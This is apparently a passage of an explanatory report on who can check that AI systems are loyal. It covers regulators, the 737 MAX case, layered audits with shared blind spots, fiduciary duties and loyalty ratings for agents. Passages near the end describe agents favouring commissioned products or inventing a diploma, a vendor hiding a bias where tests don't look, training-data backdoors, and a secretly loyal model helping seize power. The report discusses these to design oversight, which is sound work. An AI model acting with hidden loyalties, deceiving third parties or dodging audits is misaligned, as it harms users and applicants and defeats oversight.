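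Regulators often lack the technical staff they need to understand AI systems. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, which helps run the tests under the June order, has lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). A federal programme to recruit technical specialists had hired only ten people by late May, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In Europe, only eight of the 27 member states had named a national contact point for the AI Act by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. National authorities will be responsible for most AI hiring tools, so these delays affect oversight of those tools more than oversight of frontier models.

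Industry can weaken rules before they take effect. An earlier draft of the June order included a request for 90 days of access, which the White House cut to 30 after companies complained. The Brennan Center notes that the order doesn't specify what happens if testers and the developer still disagree when the period ends. Thirty days also leaves little time for a second round of tests after a fix, though a shorter period may still be reasonable because defenders need new models to find and repair flaws in their own software.

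Regulators' decisions can be hard to enforce abroad, but they can also affect people there. European authorities could fine Clearview but could not easily collect the money. The US order on Fable cut off customers worldwide who had no vote in the United States.

Governments also buy and use AI, which gives them a stake in what they regulate. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms against using Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. Some people suspected that this dispute influenced the order on Fable four months later, but allies of the administration deny this. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because a model that finds software flaws is as useful for spying as for defending government networks.

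### The Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator short of staff will be tempted to let manufacturers check their own products. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX airliner in 2017, it had long relied on Boeing employees to inspect and approve parts of the company's aircraft on the government's behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 people.

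The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was pitched too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and let it move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at once instead of 0.6. Key FAA staff did not know about this change. Some of them agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual because they thought it would operate only in rare conditions.

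In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, Boeing's flight-control software, on a Lion Air 737 MAX, and the plane crashed with 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day, the EU the day after, and the FAA a day later.

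Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines and victims' families. Another problem was that Boeing paid the salaries of the employees who did checks for the FAA. In a 2016 survey, 39% of those who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. The FAA also had too few people to notice when an approved design had changed.

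Regulators have to delegate some checks, because no agency could employ enough engineers to inspect every part of an airliner. In 2020 Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA a say in which employees Boeing appoints, and banned managers from interfering with those employees' work. The EU's planned rules for hiring tools have neither safeguard. The vendor will choose the staff who assess its tool for the CE mark, and if engineers later change the scoring, the vendor will decide whether the change is big enough to require a new assessment.

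## Can any single actor guarantee that an AI system is loyal?

Besse and colleagues argued in 2018 that nobody could check an algorithm's loyalty alone, so several bodies had to share the work. The FAA's oversight of Boeing is a related case. The agency had legal powers, its own engineers and the right to see Boeing's designs, yet key staff did not know how far Boeing had extended MCAS.

### The 2018 argument

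Besse and colleagues began with three gaps in the law. People who suspected discrimination had to prove it themselves. The duty to explain an automated decision had real force only for French public authorities. No law required anyone to publish an algorithm's error rate, although French pollsters have to publish their margins of error. Besse and colleagues doubted that responsible developers or new research would be enough to fill these gaps.

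Somebody else would therefore have to check whether people can understand a system's decisions, how accurate the decisions are and whether they are biased. An accurate system can still decide for bad reasons. One image-recognition program mistook a husky for a wolf because the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow, and it had learned to identify them by the snow. Tests on photographs like those would have shown high accuracy.

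The three aims also conflict. Removing bias from training data usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and a model that people can understand may predict less accurately than an opaque one. Someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up, and the paper suggests that the answer could differ between medicine and marketing. Anyone checking a system needs to know statistics, the law and the field in which the system works. No single actor had all of that knowledge at the time, so the paper called for several *contre-pouvoirs*, or counter-powers.

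In the English version, Besse and colleagues write that nobody can "control" algorithmic fairness, but the French verb *contrôler* usually means to check, so their claim is about checking. Checking is less than guaranteeing, so if no single actor can check an AI system's loyalty, none can guarantee it.

Besse and colleagues' own paper shows how hard it is to combine the necessary skills. Three of the four authors were mathematicians or statisticians, and the fourth was a law professor. In the October 2018 version, they wrote that French law recognised only discrimination against individuals. In the journal version that December, they cited a 2008 French law on indirect discrimination, which covers neutral-looking rules that put a group at a disadvantage.

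### What became of the bodies they named

The paper named the French and EU courts and three regulators (CNIL, the consumer protection authority DGCCRF and the competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence), and asked whether any of them had the means. Its other candidates were research and discussion platforms, ProPublica's journalists and the non-profit Bayes Impact. It described all of these as fledgling and hard to fund.

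The regulators have since gained staff and experience. CNIL grew from about 200 employees in 2018 to about 300 in 2024, and it now offers a tool for tracing how openly published AI models derive from one another. In 2021 Google paid €1.1 million after DGCCRF found that it had given hotels its own star ratings, which travellers could mistake for the official ones. The same year the Autorité de la concurrence fined Google €220 million for favouring its own advertising services, after newspaper publishers complained.

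The courts have made it harder for companies to withhold explanations of automated decisions. A phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

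France plans to spread the work under the EU's AI Act even more widely, across 17 authorities according to the article *EU AI Act Implementation*. CNIL would oversee 15 uses of AI, DGCCRF 14, and Arcom, which regulates broadcasting and online platforms, seven. According to Mondaq's *AI regulation distribution of responsibilities between French national authorities*, DGCCRF would coordinate the authorities and act as their single point of contact. DGCCRF and DGE's *Autorités françaises pour l'AI Act* (2025) assigns hiring tools to CNIL and financial institutions' services to ACPR, the financial supervisor, so the bank in the hiring-tool example would deal with CNIL about job applicants and ACPR about borrowers.

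These plans have moved slowly. France missed the August 2025 deadline for naming its authorities, and ACPR's *Encadrement et surveillance de l'IA dans le secteur financier* (2026) noted on 1 July that Parliament still had to approve ACPR's role. Arcom, DGCCRF and CNIL already cooperate on the Digital Services Act under Arcom's *Convention de coopération* (2024), and Autorité de la concurrence's *AI, competition and personal data* (2025) describes a joint seminar with CNIL.

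The other bodies have had mixed fortunes, and some were never auditors:

- **TransAlgo**, a platform at Inria, explored whether algorithms could oversee other algorithms, according to Orange, the telecoms company. One of the paper's four authors has since worked on bias at Inria's Regalia project, as the slides by Loubes and colleagues show.
- **The French Digital Council** became the AI and Digital Council in September 2025. French AI and Digital Council's *The AI and Digital Council* describes an advisory body under a minister's authority, with unpaid members who must meet at least three times a year. CIANum describes the old council's work as studying digital change, bringing people together and proposing policy.
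- **Bayes Impact** was best known in France for Bob Emploi, a website that gave job seekers personalised advice. It made algorithms more than it checked them.
- **ProPublica** still investigates companies and governments. Julia Angwin, who led its work on COMPAS, left in 2018 and co-founded The Markup, a newsroom devoted to technology, which joined the Californian news organisation CalMatters in 2024.

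The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 5* (2026) records a hearing with a co-founder of the Observatoire des algorithmes publics, a newer group that collects information about the algorithms French public authorities use.

The paper's last suggestion was an independent label that companies could earn through an audit. It cited two firms that offered such labels, the start-up Maathics and ORCAA, founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. In January 2021 HireVue, which sells hiring software, publicised an ORCAA audit as good news about its fairness, but the audit had covered only the software's use in assessing people early in their careers.

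### What each actor sees, wants and can enforce

Applied to the hiring tool, the argument that no actor suffices looks like this.

| Actor | Can see | Wants | Can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything it has chosen to record | Sales, and no scandal | Can change or withdraw the tool at once |
| Auditor | Whatever a contract or law opens to it | An accurate report, and often the next contract | Can refuse a favourable opinion |
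| Certifier | Documents, samples and staff within the agreed scope | Fees, and its accreditation | Can refuse or withdraw the certificate |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand, if it knows what to ask for | Compliance with its own law, and political support | Fines, orders and bans |
| Press or researchers | Outputs, public records and leaks | A finding that is new and holds up | Can only publish |

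The developer has the most skill and access, but it profits from the premium profiles. The regulator has the most power but less skill. A rich state could supply that skill by hiring a few hundred specialists and giving them full access, which would greatly weaken the 2018 argument from complexity. Besse and colleagues allowed for this by limiting their claim to the present.

A more lasting reason why no single actor can guarantee loyalty is that every actor has its own interests, as the table's column of wants shows, and none can credibly vouch that those interests haven't influenced its verdict. A larger budget doesn't change this. States use AI too, so somebody outside the state has to be able to check their systems.

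### From one check to several

Several checks are necessary, but they may not be enough. Suppose a vendor's tool has a hidden flaw that an auditor, a certifier and a regulator would each miss 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three would miss it 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

Now suppose that 20 of those 30 percentage points come from a blind spot that all three share. In 20% of cases, then, nobody finds the flaw. In the other 80%, each check misses one flaw in eight, which brings its total back to 30%. The chance that all three miss is

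0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 20.2%

| Checks | Chance that all miss the flaw |
|---|---|
| One | 30% |
| Three independent checks | 2.7% |
| Three checks with a shared blind spot | 20.2% |
| Four checks with a shared blind spot | 20.0% |
| Three with a shared blind spot, and a poor one without it | 12.1% |

The poor check in the last row misses 60% of flaws, twice as many as each of the others. It still helps far more than a fourth check of the usual kind, because it sometimes finds flaws that the others cannot. A newspaper with little technical skill but a source willing to talk inside the company could be such a check.

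The premium profiles show how several checks can miss the same problem. The auditor compares the scores of women and men because the vendor made a claim about them. The certifier asks whether the vendor ran that comparison, and the regulator asks for the results. A researcher sends the bank paired CVs that differ only in the first name. All four have done their jobs without varying the profile. The European platform audits had a similar weakness because competing auditors accepted the platforms' own definitions.

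For years, Dutch officials and judges missed the same problem. The tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It used foreign nationality as a warning sign in its risk model, and it reclaimed the full benefit over small errors in paperwork. Parents could appeal, but until October 2019 the highest administrative court accepted the authority's all-or-nothing reading of the law. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017, and journalists, a parents' lawyer and two members of parliament pursued the matter. In 2020 the data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and in January 2021 the government resigned. Having several checks did work in the end, but only after many families had fallen deep into debt.

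Some checks that look separate depend on the same evidence. If a label rests on a certificate, and the certificate rests on documents the vendor wrote, a false document defeats both. Someone also has to act on the flaws that a check finds. If the regulator acts on only half of the flaws the press reports, half of those that only the press finds will remain.

Adding checks also makes it more likely that a sound tool will wrongly fail one. If three independent checks each wrongly fail sound tools 10% of the time, a sound tool has a 27% chance of failing at least one. Its vendor needs a way to contest findings, and buyers need to see the evidence behind them.

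### Diffuse responsibility and false reassurance

When several checkers review an AI system, each can assume that another has done the work. If this makes each of them miss 67% of flaws instead of 30%, three independent checkers together miss about 30%, the same share as one careful checker working alone.

This is a good reason to assign each question to a named body and to make every report state what its author did not examine, but a weaker reason to have only one checker. France's single point of contact should help people who don't know which of 17 authorities to approach, provided DGCCRF follows up on what it passes along.

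Weak checks can also do harm by reassuring people. Suppose 80% of hiring tools are sound, sound tools always pass, and each check passes 30% of unsound ones. After a tool passes one check, the chance that it is unsound is about 7%. After it passes three checks with the shared blind spot, the chance is still nearly 5%. But a bank that believes the three checks are independent will put it below 1%.

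A bad check can do harm even when better ones exist, because buyers who trust it may skip a check that works. The bank should ask whether each certifier and auditor gathered its own evidence.

### One strong authority or a technical proof

A single powerful authority would make it clear to applicants where to complain, and it could bring scarce specialists together instead of competing with 16 others for them. Rottembourg argues that opening up large platforms' algorithms will take "critical masses" of staff from several disciplines. The French plan partly meets this need by having the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and PEReN, the state's digital expertise unit, support all the authorities.

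However, when a country relies on a single authority, problems that authority misses can go uncaught. In the Dutch case, the state had made the faulty system, and its highest administrative court had backed it. A strong regulator and a free press do different jobs, and a country can concentrate technical staff and legal powers in one agency while still letting outsiders test systems, publish findings and sue. That combination seems better than 17 weak authorities or one that nobody can question.

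Technical proof has a narrower role. A zero-knowledge proof can show which model produced an answer, and a proof about the hiring tool's code could show that the premium profile is not among its inputs. Such proofs come as close to a guarantee as any check can, but only for the stated property. If the job site gave premium members a better CV template and the tool scored well-formatted CVs higher, paying members would still gain an advantage even though the proof held. Somebody has to decide which properties to prove and then look for what the proof leaves out.

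### A legal duty of loyalty

The law could also require companies to be loyal. Lawyers and trustees are fiduciaries, so they must put the interests of the people they serve before their own. In English and American law, a fiduciary who takes a secret commission generally has to hand it over, even if the client lost nothing. If the hiring-tool vendor owed the bank such a duty, the bank could claim the vendor's income from the five-point bonus without proving that it had hired worse candidates.

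The American law professor Jack Balkin has proposed similar duties for online companies that hold people's data. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, who may profit from practices that hurt users. This is a serious problem for a company that depends on advertising, but it doesn't defeat the idea altogether, because directors must obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable, and for-profit law firms and hospitals manage similar conflicts.

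*Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents*, by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, describes how the duty might apply to AI agents that shop for people. In its example, Bob asks his agent for the best dishwasher within his budget. A loyal agent compares prices, efficiency and reliability according to Bob's priorities, while a disloyal one favours the manufacturer that pays the agent's provider the highest commission.

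The workshop considered three possible relationships between Bob and the provider. As a fiduciary, the provider must put Bob's interests first. As a contractor, it owes him whatever their contract specifies. As a mere supplier of technology, it leaves all the risk to him, as some current terms of use do. Consumer Reports suggests the first role could attract customers who want an agent they can trust, although the third looks safest for the provider.

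A duty of loyalty would change what happens after somebody discovers the commission, but it wouldn't reveal it to Bob, who ends up with a working dishwasher and no reason to complain. The workshop's participants therefore also wanted independent audits of agents and tests in simulated environments. The legal duty makes these checks more valuable, because a finding of disloyalty then leads to a remedy.

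### Ratings for loyal agents

Stanford and Consumer Reports are working on tests of whether AI agents are loyal. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* sets out plans for an open, neutral rating service. The service would test agents in sandboxes, closed environments where mistakes do no damage, and use a language model to rate their loyalty.

A tester can measure one kind of disloyalty without knowing which dishwasher is best. Suppose the tester runs Bob's request 200 times with a commission on one model and 200 times without it. If the agent picks that model in 50% of the runs with the commission and 35% of the runs without it, the commission has almost certainly influenced the agent, because chance would produce so large a gap in only about one in 500 such tests. But the tester must be able to switch the commission on and off, which may require the provider's help.

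The language-model judge is better suited to evaluating conversations, such as whether the agent asked Bob about the things he cared about. But it could share the agent's faults, especially if one company made both. Dubash and Friedler found that models rank their own makers' products slightly too high. Raters should use judges from several companies and have people check a sample of the verdicts.

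People who want a label for loyal agents disagree on what it should certify. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a discussion with the GliaNet Alliance, which asks companies to pledge fiduciary duties to their users. Participants disagreed on whether a loyal agent must advance its user's interests or only avoid harming them, and on whether the label should have three tiers or a simple pass mark. They also considered who might award it, including Consumer Reports itself, a new professional association and a movement like B Corp, which certifies companies on social and environmental standards. Consumer Reports also develops tools for consumers, so it could end up rating competitors of its own products.

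### Loyal to whom?

Bob and his agent's provider are easy to tell apart, but many systems affect more people. *AI Loyalty by Design* (Aguirre, Reiner and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an AI system's creator, the intermediary that operates it and the end user. The vendor created the hiring tool and the bank operates it, but the applicants it scores don't use it in any ordinary sense.

The tool could be loyal to the bank and still treat applicants badly. It might reject everyone with a gap in their CV to save recruiters' time, and the vendor might say so openly. An auditor working for the bank would find nothing disloyal, but a trade union or an equality body would object because the rule shuts out many people who have cared for children or been ill.

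An AI agent can also be too loyal to its user. An agent acting for an applicant might help its user most by inventing a diploma. Lawyers face a similar temptation, so the law requires them to be loyal to their clients but forbids them to lie to the court. AI agents need similar limits, and neither the user nor the provider should set them, because the harm falls on other people.

Besse and colleagues left this question open. Their definition requires a decision to be as accurate as possible in the interest of the person concerned "and/or" the community, although the two interests can differ. An accurate prediction that an applicant will often be ill serves the bank and harms the applicant, while the public benefits when chronically ill people find work. This is another reason to have several checkers, because even one that never made a mistake would have to choose whose interests to examine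 first, and the people it put last would want another checker.

Aguirre and colleagues advise putting end users first and disclosing any remaining conflicts of interest, which works well for a shopping assistant. For the hiring tool, it is more realistic to demand that the vendor state whom the tool serves, that the tool serve nobody else in secret, and that the law set a minimum standard for how applicants are treated.

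### Guarantees and the odds of discovery

An actor could guarantee loyalty only by making disloyalty impossible or by being certain to catch it before it did harm. No combination of checks achieves this. Even the three independent checks in the earlier example together miss one flaw in 37.

Deterrence requires much less. Suppose the five-point bonus earns the vendor an extra €1 million a year in profile sales, and exposure would cost it €5 million in fines and lost customers. The vendor should expect to lose money on the bonus if the chance of exposure exceeds 20% a year. At 25% a year, it would have a 24% chance of keeping its secret for five years.

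This calculation assumes that each year offers a new chance to find the flaw. If the auditor, the certifier and the regulator all repeat last year's tests, they are no more likely to find a flaw in their shared blind spot in the fifth year than in the first. A vendor that knows the tests can also put its bonus there deliberately, so the 20% figure for the blind spot fits accidental flaws better than planned ones. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, knew exactly what a laboratory test looked like. Auditors can respond by changing their methods without warning. Regulators can reward and protect staff who come forward, since an engineer who helped build the bonus knows where it is.

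Deterrence also fails when the developer doesn't know about the disloyalty, for instance when an attacker planted it in the training data. And it offers little protection when a single act could do irreversible damage, as when a model with a secret loyalty helps its beneficiary seize power. For systems that could do such damage, the checks have to come before release, and a developer that cannot show enough evidence of loyalty has to limit what the system can do.
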